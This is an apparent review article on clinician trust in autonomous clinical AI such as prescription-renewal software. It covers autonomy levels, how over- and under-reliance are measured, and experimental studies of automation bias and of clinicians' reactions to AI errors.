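# Clinician trust in autonomous clinical AI: responses to error, fit with clinical practice and monitoring after deployment

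## What autonomous clinical AI is and what it means to trust it

Autonomous clinical AI is software that carries out a clinical action without a clinician approving that particular case. Prescription renewal is the clearest current example. A patient asks for more of a regular medicine, and the software checks the record and sends an order to the pharmacy before any prescriber has looked at the request.

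Computers have helped with prescribing for decades. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, describe the older systems as largely fixed rules that checked for drug interactions, helped with dosing and raised an alert when a value crossed a threshold. A clinician still made the decision and carried it out. Most clinical AI still works under that kind of supervision, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, published in June 2026. One exception is a pilot that Utah launched in January 2026, in which an AI system issues routine prescription renewals itself, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*.

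### One renewal request, handled three ways

A patient has taken lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, at the same dose for four years and wants another 90-day supply. Lisinopril can raise potassium levels in the blood, so renewing the prescription safely requires checking the patient's latest blood test and any new medicines.

The AI might read the record and recommend renewal, and the physician then decides whether to write the order. It might instead fill in the order (drug, dose, quantity, pharmacy) and place it in a queue, where the physician can send it with one click. Or it might send the order itself, and the physician may never hear of the request.

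The medical judgement can be identical in all three arrangements, but who has the power to act on it differs. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses this difference to sort clinical AI into five autonomy levels. The right-hand column below applies those levels to the lisinopril request.

| Level | Name | The lisinopril request |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The AI displays the dose history and the last potassium result. |
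| A1 | Advisory decision support | The AI recommends renewal; the physician writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The AI prepares the order; nothing leaves until the physician authorises it. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The AI renews alone within fixed limits and passes other requests to a clinician. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The AI runs the treatment over months and changes the dose as new readings arrive. |

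Autonomous clinical AI, as defined above, begins at A3. A system's level depends on whether it has authority to execute the action and whether a human authorises each case. Liu and Liu also describe other features, such as how far ahead the system acts and how much its scope can adapt, but these do not determine the level.

Liu and Liu name two boundaries on this scale. One, the action-enablement boundary, lies between A1 and A2, where the AI starts to prepare something executable. At A2 a mistake is already written as an order and takes one click to release, whereas at A1 somebody would still have to turn the recommendation into an order. Liu and Liu therefore require the clinician's authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Informed authorisation is hard to ensure, because a physician at the end of a clinic can formally authorise forty prepared renewals by clicking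 through them without properly reviewing each one. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 scoping review, notes that a signature documents a checkpoint but doesn't demonstrate effective oversight, which also takes adequate information, time, competence and a practical ability to stop the process. A service designed as A2 can therefore operate close to A3 when clinicians are busy.

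At the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, the system begins to act without anyone approving the case at the time. Other schemes put their main boundary in about the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has levels from L0 to L5 and places the critical transition at Level 3, where the system moves from advice to delegated execution. Clinicians also seem to recognize this boundary without prompting. Physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* distinguished AI that supports a decision from AI that takes over parts of the work, though the interviewers' briefing had not explicitly introduced the distinction.

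Utah may soon write a similar distinction into law. On 24 November 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft legislation, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises. The draft defines three classes of system. "Assistive" systems take no clinical action without a licensed provider's affirmative decision, "directive" systems act before review under an approved written protocol, and "integrated autonomous" systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. These classes do not separate A1 from A2, since an assistive system could sit anywhere from A0 to A2. But the draft does help classify a hypothetical service that queues each renewal and sends it at five o'clock unless a physician objects. Under the draft, that chance to object does not count as meaningful review. Nobody has authorised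 the individual case in Liu and Liu's sense either, so the service belongs at A3.

None of these schemes has had much testing. Liu and Liu's article is a viewpoint, the dental scale is conceptual, and Utah's office calls its draft "not set in stone". Liu and Liu ask for independent studies of whether different people would give the same system the same level.

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. The same software might renew a lisinopril prescription by itself (A3), prepare a dose change for approval (A2) and comment on a possible interaction (A1). In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose also dividing the work by patient, so that the AI acts alone on cases that meet defined criteria and only supports clinicians on the rest.

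The autonomy level also does not measure how dangerous a task is. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* gives the example of an internal administrative summary and a consent explanation for trial participants, which may share a level but differ greatly in their consequences. Similarly, renewing lisinopril and renewing an opioid would both be A3. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy, including A4, as optional. They think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks, and that choosing a level is a separate judgement about evidence and possible harm.

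### Trust, reliance and the example service

Trust is a clinician's willingness to depend on the system under uncertainty. It is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the clinician does with the system's output, whether that is to accept, change, reject or ignore it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that draws on work in aviation, shipping and process control, argued for keeping the two apart. They borrowed a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust sits in the middle of that chain and reliance at the end. (Strictly, Lee and See would class "willingness" as an intention. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, and Wong and colleagues define trust as a willingness all the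 same. The disagreement matters little here, because everyone involved separates trust from the behaviour that may follow it.)

The distinction between trust and reliance matters in practice because trust is not the only influence on behaviour. A physician who distrusts the renewal software but has sixty requests and ten minutes may accept them all. A colleague who thinks well of it may still recheck every chart because she knows these patients and trusts herself more. Lee and See list workload, time pressure and self-confidence among the influences on reliance. They cite a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

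A trust questionnaire is thus a poor substitute for a record of what clinicians did, but much of the research depends on questionnaires. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 explicitly measured trust, and 41 of those did so mainly by self-report. Of the 140, 88 were about diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans, so findings about reliance need some care when applied to prescribing.

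To illustrate how reliance can be counted, suppose a group of clinics receives 2,000 prescription renewal requests a month and its AI decides 1% of them, or 20, wrongly. The 1% is illustrative, not an estimate of any real system's error rate. The AI might renew a prescription that it should have refused or passed on, or refuse a request that it should have granted. For example, it might renew lisinopril for a patient whose potassium tested high last month.

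If the service first runs at A2, where a clinician accepts or rejects each decision before it takes effect, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** (1,980 a month) | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI wrong** (20 a month) | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output. It is produced by automation bias, the tendency to let the machine's answer replace one's own checking. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output, and one of its causes is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even where it performs well. Calibrated reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output, which keeps cases in the top left and bottom right cells.

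The overall acceptance rate does not show whether a clinician's trust is well calibrated. Two clinicians, Dr Adams and Dr Brown, could each review the whole month's requests, accepting 1,980 and rejecting 20. Dr Adams might reject exactly the 20 wrong decisions, while Dr Brown rejects 20 correct ones and accepts all 20 errors. Both would have an acceptance rate of 99%, and both might give the system the same score on a trust questionnaire. A clinician who accepted everything without reading it would accept the same 20 errors as Dr Brown but delay fewer patients.

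The table's columns no longer apply at A3, because no clinician accepts or rejects a case before the order goes out. All 20 wrong decisions therefore take effect unless a pharmacist or the patient notices. A clinician sees a request first only through escalation, when the system passes a case to a clinician instead of deciding it. Reliance becomes a standing choice about which drugs the system may renew and how closely anyone checks its work afterwards. One such check is an audit sample, a random share of completed cases that clinicians review. It can expose the lisinopril error in time to phone the patient, but not in time to prevent the renewal.

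### Why high trust is not a safety goal

Lee and See begin with examples of too much trust in automation and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See conclude that trust should match what the automation can do, and they give designers a rule: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." The idea of calibrated reliance draws heavily on their aim of appropriate reliance.

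Medicine has examples of both too little trust in automation and too much. Wong and colleagues point to medication alerts so frequent and unspecific that clinicians override many of them, including some that matter. They also cite radiologists who rely too heavily on computer-aided detection and read images less well as a result, and the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software failures caused severe harm when operators depended on it too much.

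Suppose the clinicians reviewing the example service's output currently reject 15 of its 20 wrong decisions each month, but also needlessly reject 100 of the right ones. A campaign of reassuring presentations then persuades them to accept every decision. Trust scores would rise and 100 patients a month would no longer wait for an unnecessary second look, but 15 more errors a month would go through. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how those 15 errors affect patients, which trust scores don't measure.

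Trust can also rise without any change in the system's capabilities. In studies that Lee and See review, people trusted an interface more when it had cool colours and a balanced layout, surface features with no obvious link to what the system can do. Wong and colleagues therefore distinguish actual trustworthiness, meaning the system's competence and governance, from the trustworthiness that users perceive.

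Trust that matches a system's capability on average can still be wrong for a particular task or moment. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that differs between the parts of a system, and "temporal specificity" for trust that follows changes in capability from one moment to the next. A clinician might have good reason to depend on the renewal service for lisinopril but much less reason to depend on it for lithium, because a small change in the blood level of lithium can be toxic. A single question about trust in "the AI" would not capture this difference.

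People who are inclined to trust automation are not necessarily worse at catching its failures. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but they say this needs further study.

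### What the system has to deserve

To be fit to depend on, a system must be clinically aligned as well as accurate. Clinical alignment means that its behaviour agrees with sound clinical standards, local practice, its permitted scope and the patient's goals. A prescription renewal can follow the guideline perfectly and still be misaligned if the patient and her doctor agreed last week to stop the drug.

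The match can also worsen over time. Drift is a change over time in patients, data, practice or software that alters the system's performance. If the laboratory changed the format of its potassium results and the software could no longer read them, the 20 monthly errors might become 40. Clinicians whose trust was well placed in March would then be over-trusting the system in April, even though their trust had not changed. Post-deployment monitoring is the planned measurement of the system, its users and patient outcomes after the system enters use. It includes users because their reliance on the system can also change. Strong and colleagues want ongoing monitoring to be able to detect shifts in clinicians' reliance, as well as drift and misuse.

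Premature autonomy means letting a system act alone before there is adequate evidence, monitoring or clinical agreement for that task. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out multistep work) similarly makes clinical authority conditional on evidence. Some of that evidence can come from a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people giving care. For the example service, a silent trial could show whether the error rate was nearer 1% or 5% before the system affected any patient's prescription.

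## Measuring how often clinicians accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Nobody reviewing live renewal requests knows which of the AI's decisions are wrong, so ordinary use does not show how often clinicians accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Researchers instead test clinicians on cases where the right answer has been established, for example by a biopsy or an expert's review. They attach AI output that is right for some cases and wrong for others. Clinicians decide each case without knowing whether the output is right, and the researchers record their decisions.

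Two rates come out of the table:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs shown
- Under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs shown

Each rate has its own denominator. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from authors who divide by something else, such as all cases or all changes of mind.

Some researchers only ask clinicians to accept or reject each output. Others also collect the clinician's answer without the AI to see whether the AI changed it, since a clinician who agrees with a wrong output may have been about to make the same mistake alone. Researchers can also randomise clinicians to sound or flawed advice and compare their scores, which measures the harm from flawed advice without counting acceptances.

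### Why questionnaires and override rates are not enough

Few studies have compared clinicians' reliance on AI with whether its output was right. Most of the 57 trust studies in Strong and colleagues' review used self-report. Some studies used several methods, so the counts overlap: 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 looked at behaviour such as overrides. Only 6 used a calibration measure, which links trust or reliance to whether the output was right. Strong and colleagues concluded that this literature can't show how much stated trust differs from observed reliance, or in which direction. Another 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together.

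An override rate at least describes behaviour, and a hospital can often calculate it from its logs. But, as with Dr Adams and Dr Brown, the same rate can result from very different decisions. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's advice in 395 of those and rejected it in 104.

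Clinicians rejected the AI's advice 21% of the time, but only 33 of the 104 rejections ended in a correct diagnosis, compared with 379 of the 395 acceptances. Junior residents did worst, reaching a correct diagnosis after only 8 of their 48 rejections. Not all of the rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis were of good advice, since the clinician and the AI could both be wrong.

### A pilot in which half the wrong advice got through

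In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians, recruited through a paid online panel, to accept or reject advice from an AI. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong.

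For each case, participants accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings. Participants learned whether the AI had been right only after submitting their decision and ratings, and they gained 10 points for a good decision or lost 10 for a bad one.

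Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). The second figure is less reliable because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections, all from the half of participants who had only 45 seconds per case. Without those decisions, participants accepted 374 of 724 wrong recommendations (51.7%) and rejected 86 of 654 right ones (13.1%). The estimate of over-reliance rises slightly, while the estimate of under-reliance falls by a fifth.

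Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by an average of 0.77 points after adjustment for other factors (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04). They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations, so someone looking only at the trust scores might have overestimated how well they could tell when the AI was wrong. These results don't show that individuals spotted errors and accepted them anyway, because the difference in trust is an average and the analysis did not test whether a person's trust in a recommendation led to that person's decision about it.

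Participants who said beforehand that they wanted to use AI in their practice gave higher trust scores, by about 0.39 points for each step on a five-point scale. But their baseline trust in AI, which is closer to what most questionnaires ask about, was not clearly associated with their trust in particular recommendations after adjustment for the other factors. Participants also trusted the AI less on cases they found difficult.

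Trust fell slightly over the session, by 0.027 points per case, or roughly half a point from the first case to the last. It fell in one of the two sets of cases and stayed flat in the other. The sets differed in content, in where the later errors fell and in whether there was a time limit, so the pilot can't show which of these mattered.

The acceptance figures show no sign that participants became better at catching errors. The AI made its first mistake in the fifth case, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. The group then accepted 346 of the 680 later wrong recommendations (51%), even though participants lost points each time they did so. The later errors may have been harder to spot, however, because each was in a different case.

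The 50% should not be taken as an estimate for prescribers. Nurses do not ordinarily make all primary care diagnoses or prescribe independently, so many participants were judging work outside their usual role. ChatGPT drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook as a reference, and a single physician approved them. Nobody checked the participants' credentials, and participants lost points for mistakes rather than harming a patient. Choudhury and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and contrast them with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied on AI rather little and followed its correct advice more than its incorrect advice.

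### From half wrong to one in a hundred

With those reservations, the pilot's rates give a first idea of what review might achieve in the example service, where the AI makes the wrong decision on 20 of 2,000 requests each month.

| | Pilot | Example service, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 374 of 748 | 10 of 20 |
| Right outputs rejected | 112 of 680 | 326 of 1,980 |
| Rejections that stopped an error | 374 of 486 (77%) | 10 of 336 (3%) |

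The clinicians in the two columns behave identically, but their rejections are correct much less often in the service. In the pilot, a clinician who rejected a recommendation was usually right. In the service, about 33 patients would wait for an unnecessary second look for every error that review stopped (about 27 using only the pilot's recorded decisions). This happens because errors are rare in the service. With 1,980 good decisions, even a modest tendency to reject them produces many unnecessary reviews.

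Clinicians' behaviour would probably change too. When half the advice is wrong and a score appears after every case, they have good reason to be suspicious. A physician who has approved several hundred sound renewals in a row has learned that checking rarely finds anything, so she would probably accept more advice, both right and wrong. That would mean more over-reliance and less under-reliance than in the pilot. If, to use invented percentages, reviewers accepted 80% of wrong decisions and rejected 2% of right ones, 16 errors a month would get through and about 40 patients would wait. Only the direction of the change is a serious guess. None of the studies described here gave clinicians the same cases at several error rates. Strong and colleagues ask for research that links reliance to correctness "under varying error rates and time pressure".

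A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues came somewhat closer to real use because the AI built up a good record first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is still far higher than 1 in 100.

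Testing at a realistic error rate takes many cases, which helps explain why researchers avoid it. At an error rate of 1%, each clinician would have to review 1,000 cases to see ten wrong outputs. Measuring over-reliance in the live service would also be slow. Estimating the over-reliance rate to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 wrong decisions. The service would take five months to produce that many, and somebody would have to recheck all 10,000 requests from that period to find them.

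Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because researchers usually show participants everything they need to detect the mistake. In the renewal service, a real error could be something missing from the screen, such as a high potassium result that the software failed to load. A reviewer who read only the AI's summary could not catch it.

### Whether the AI changed the decision

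A clinician who accepts a wrong output might have made the same error without the AI. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, collected diagnoses with and without AI, so their data can separate the errors the AI caused from those it failed to prevent. The 22 endoscopists in the study watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, and judged whether these showed cancerous or precancerous changes. The breakdown covers 1,034 pairs of decisions.

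| Diagnosis without AI → with AI | AI right (880) | AI wrong (154) |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 629 | 50 |
| Right → wrong | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong → right | 86 | 5 |
| Wrong → wrong | 154 | 79 |

When the AI was wrong, the endoscopists were also wrong in 99 of 154 decisions (64%). In 79 of those 99, they were wrong without the AI too, so a simple accept-or-reject table, which would count all 99 as over-reliance, would overstate the AI's influence. A fairer estimate uses only the 70 diagnoses they got right without the AI. When given its wrong advice, they got 20 of those (29%) wrong.

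Under-reliance was the bigger problem in this study. The endoscopists gave a wrong final diagnosis in 165 of the 880 decisions where the AI was right, mostly because they stuck with their own initial mistake. Their accuracy rose from 69% without AI to 74% with it, while the AI alone was right 85% of the time. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have avoided 165 errors and lost 55 correct diagnoses.

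That supports deferring to this AI on these videos. But the argument depends on the AI being much more accurate than its users, and on treating a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally serious. Few clinicians would accept the second assumption.

In this study, 31 of the 710 diagnoses that were right without AI became wrong with it, which is about 4%. According to the abstract, 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but the detailed figures show that this 9% is 11 of 122 changes of mind and covers only the changes that went against correct AI advice.

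### A randomised trial of flawed advice

The best evidence that wrong advice itself lowers physicians' performance comes from a trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources.

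The investigators randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the AI's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in marked the answers. Under the scoring set out in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned credit for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final choice and sensible next steps. The score therefore measured the quality of participants' reasoning as well as whether they reached the correct diagnosis.

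Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and it was 18.3 points for the top diagnosis alone. Only three of the six cases in the flawed group had planted errors, so the loss on those cases may have been larger than these averages suggest. It would have been around 28 points if scores on the other three cases were unaffected.

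Because the trial was randomised, it is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between easy and hard cases. But every participant could consult the AI, so the trial can't show whether physicians with sometimes-flawed advice did worse than they would have done without AI. It also doesn't report how many of the planted errors each physician accepted, so its 14 points can't replace the pilot's 50% in the renewal calculation.

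The most worrying detail is that bad advice lowered these physicians' scores even though their course had covered the critical evaluation of AI output. The training may have reduced the effect somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, accuracy cues shown beside the AI's recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points.

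### Ranking an answer first is different from accepting it

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied AI that searches guidelines and uses calculators as it works, the kind more likely to run a renewal service. They compared OpenAI's o3 model equipped with these tools, o3 without them, and the older GPT-4o. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases with medical images, from sources such as board exams. For each case, a physician ranked the three models' answers by willingness to adopt them.

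Reported over-reliance was lower with the agentic version (23.9%) than with the same model without tools (27.4%). Reported aversion to correct answers was also lower, at 4.6% compared with 52.9%.

These percentages are calculated from small and unequal numbers of answers. The agentic model was right in 34.9% of cases, or about 110 of the 315, so the 23.9% is 49 of about 205 wrong answers and the 4.6% is 5 of about 110 right ones. Without tools, the model was right about 70 times, and the 52.9% is 37 of those right answers.

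More importantly, Yan and colleagues counted an answer as trusted only if the physician ranked it first of the three. When two models were right, the one ranked second counted as a case of aversion, even if the physician would have been willing to use it. When all three were wrong, the one ranked first still counted as over-reliance. Ranking the answers at random would put each model first a third of the time, giving an over-reliance rate of 33% on its wrong answers, which is higher than the figure for either version. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about which model physicians prefer, but it doesn't estimate how often they would approve a wrong order.

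The physicians preferred the agentic model's visible reasoning to that of the version without tools in 265 cases. The agentic model was right in only about 110 cases, so at least 155 of the reasoning traces they preferred led to a wrong answer. (A separate AI model marked answers as right if they contained the reference answer.) Seeing the steps evidently made the output more persuasive.

### Are novices or experts more exposed?

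Most studies that compare experience levels find that wrong advice harms novices more. The starkest result comes from *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested software that highlights autism-related behaviours in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without.

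Participants made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the software's advice was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was incorrect. Trainees got 11 of 16 decisions right with correct advice and 0 of 4 with incorrect advice. Clinicians who had finished their medical training got 9 of 16 right with correct advice and 4 of 6 with incorrect advice. Participants were about as confident when the advice was incorrect as when it was correct.

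These numbers are small. The 40.0% is 4 of 10 decisions about just two children. Participants working without the software were right 66.7% of the time, slightly more often than those who received correct advice, which suggests that chance and the choice of cases could be having a large effect on the results. Leroy and colleagues also mistakenly left a sentence in one child's notes stating that the child had autism. Of the six participants who saw those notes with the software's incorrect suggestion of no autism, only two reached the right decision, compared with three of the six who saw the same notes without the software.

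Larger studies mostly also suggest that more experienced clinicians are better at resisting wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, accuracy with wrong suggestions was 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, found that wrong AI estimates clearly lowered accuracy among early-stage residents, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same. Choudhury and colleagues found a larger gap in trust between right and wrong advice among participants with more than ten years' experience, but this result was exploratory and reflects what participants said about the advice, not whether they accepted it.

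The Barrett's study does not fit this pattern. Wrong AI advice overturned correct diagnoses at nearly the same rate among experts (5 of 18, or 28%) and non-experts (15 of 52, or 29%). The study included only four experts, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

The experts in that study were, however, less likely to accept correct advice. When their own diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's 28% of the time, compared with 38% for non-experts. Similarly, in the ear study, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, while junior residents accepted it in 80%. Experience seems to make clinicians less likely to change their minds, which protects them from bad advice but also means they benefit less from good advice.

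*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI support for spotting collapsed lungs, cites earlier research to argue that both the benefits and the risks are concentrated among junior readers. In its own results, however, emergency medicine specialists improved greatly on subtle cases, so senior clinicians can benefit too. Strong and colleagues treat the idea that novices benefit most as a hypothesis, partly because studies define expertise so differently.

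Assigning senior physicians to review the example service's renewals would therefore probably stop more of the 20 errors but also cause more needless rejections among the other 1,980 decisions. None of these studies tested prescription renewal, so the size of these effects is unknown. The experience that helps in reviewing renewals may also include knowing the patient. A newly qualified doctor who saw the patient last week might catch an error that a senior colleague who knows the drug well but has never met the patient would miss.

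## What seeing the AI fail does to clinicians' trust

Clinicians who review an AI's work eventually learn about some of the errors they missed. A pharmacist might phone a physician, who still has forty requests to review, about a lisinopril renewal she approved for a patient with high potassium. It would be sensible for her to read the remaining requests more carefully, but she might also start rejecting good renewals or go back to handling every request herself.

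Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this kind of overreaction in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). They asked people to stake a reward on forecasts from either a statistical model or a human. People who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

The participants were not clinicians, and they had to choose between the model and a person. Clinicians reviewing AI output normally use their own judgement as well, and can accept one output and reject the next. Algorithm aversion would apply to them only if seeing an error both lowered their trust and led them to reject correct output. Several clinical studies have found that trust falls after an error, but there is much less evidence on whether clinicians then reject correct output.

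### Trust ratings after an error

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, measured how much 50 US pharmacists trusted an AI that recognises pills. The pharmacists used it to help them compare photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images. Each checked 100 bottles with the AI's advice visible from the start, and another 100 in which the advice appeared only if it contradicted the pharmacist's decision. After every bottle, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, and they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. The AI was normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers chose cases on which it was right only 79% of the time.

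Trust changed by about 3 points on average after a right answer and 16 after a wrong one, an imbalance researchers call negativity bias. Each error changed trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, so the effect of an error shrank by roughly 8 points over twenty errors. Kim and colleagues excluded the most extreme changes from the analysis, so these averages may understate the sharpest reactions.

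In a radiography study, trust in the AI fell even though nobody told participants when it was wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant was assigned three examinations. They read the images first without AI, then with a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

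On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Participants presumably lowered their ratings when the AI disagreed with them or highlighted an irrelevant part of the image. But disagreement did not reliably indicate that the AI was wrong, because participants' own first readings were right only about 52% of the time. Sixteen of the 94 participants gave no final rating, so some of the fall could also be due to differences between those who finished the study and those who didn't.

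Clinicians report less trust in an AI that makes mistakes, at least in the short term. Trust also declined slightly in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot.

### Decisions do not simply follow the ratings

In Rainey and colleagues' study, trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points among both students and qualified radiographers, but students said its diagnosis had changed their mind 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3, though the study was too small to be sure of either fall.

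An earlier pharmacist trial is a better test of whether people abandon an AI that keeps making visible mistakes. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists check 100 bottles with AI advice and 100 without. Half the pharmacists, chosen at random, also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. The AI gave wrong advice on 18 of its 100 bottles, approving 2 wrong drugs and rejecting 16 right ones. Pharmacists learned the correct answer after each bottle.

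The table gives the percentage of decisions that pharmacists got right.

| AI's advice | No AI | AI without certainty chart | AI with certainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a wrong drug (good advice) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Approves a right drug (good advice) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Approves a wrong drug (bad advice) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Rejects a right drug (bad advice) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

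Pharmacists still followed some of the AI's advice despite its repeated errors, both when it was good and when it was bad. They caught more wrong drugs with the AI than without it. But when the AI without the chart objected to a correctly filled bottle, they rejected the bottle 18.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% when they worked alone. They did this even though 16 of the AI's 38 objections were mistaken.

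These results are evidence against lasting, wholesale aversion to the AI. They don't rule out brief aversion, in which a pharmacist ignores the AI for the next few bottles after an error, because Lester and colleagues averaged decisions over the whole session. The 2026 experiment doesn't settle this either, because Kim and colleagues did not analyse the decisions that followed each change in trust. Pharmacists also checked different bottles without AI than with it, which makes comparisons with the "No AI" column less reliable.

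Lester and colleagues describe the certainty chart as a safeguard against advice to approve a wrong drug, but the evidence for this is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such errors, so the accuracy rates of 83.3% and 76.7% correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

### Rejecting an obvious error

Intensive-care physicians were good at stopping dangerous advice in a simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a mock ward with a mannequin, charts and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the supposed AI doses, four safe and two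 unsafe for each physician.

Physicians also said whether they would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically, a situation close to supervising an A3 system. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract compares 92% with 29%, but only the 92% includes cases in which physicians asked for senior help.

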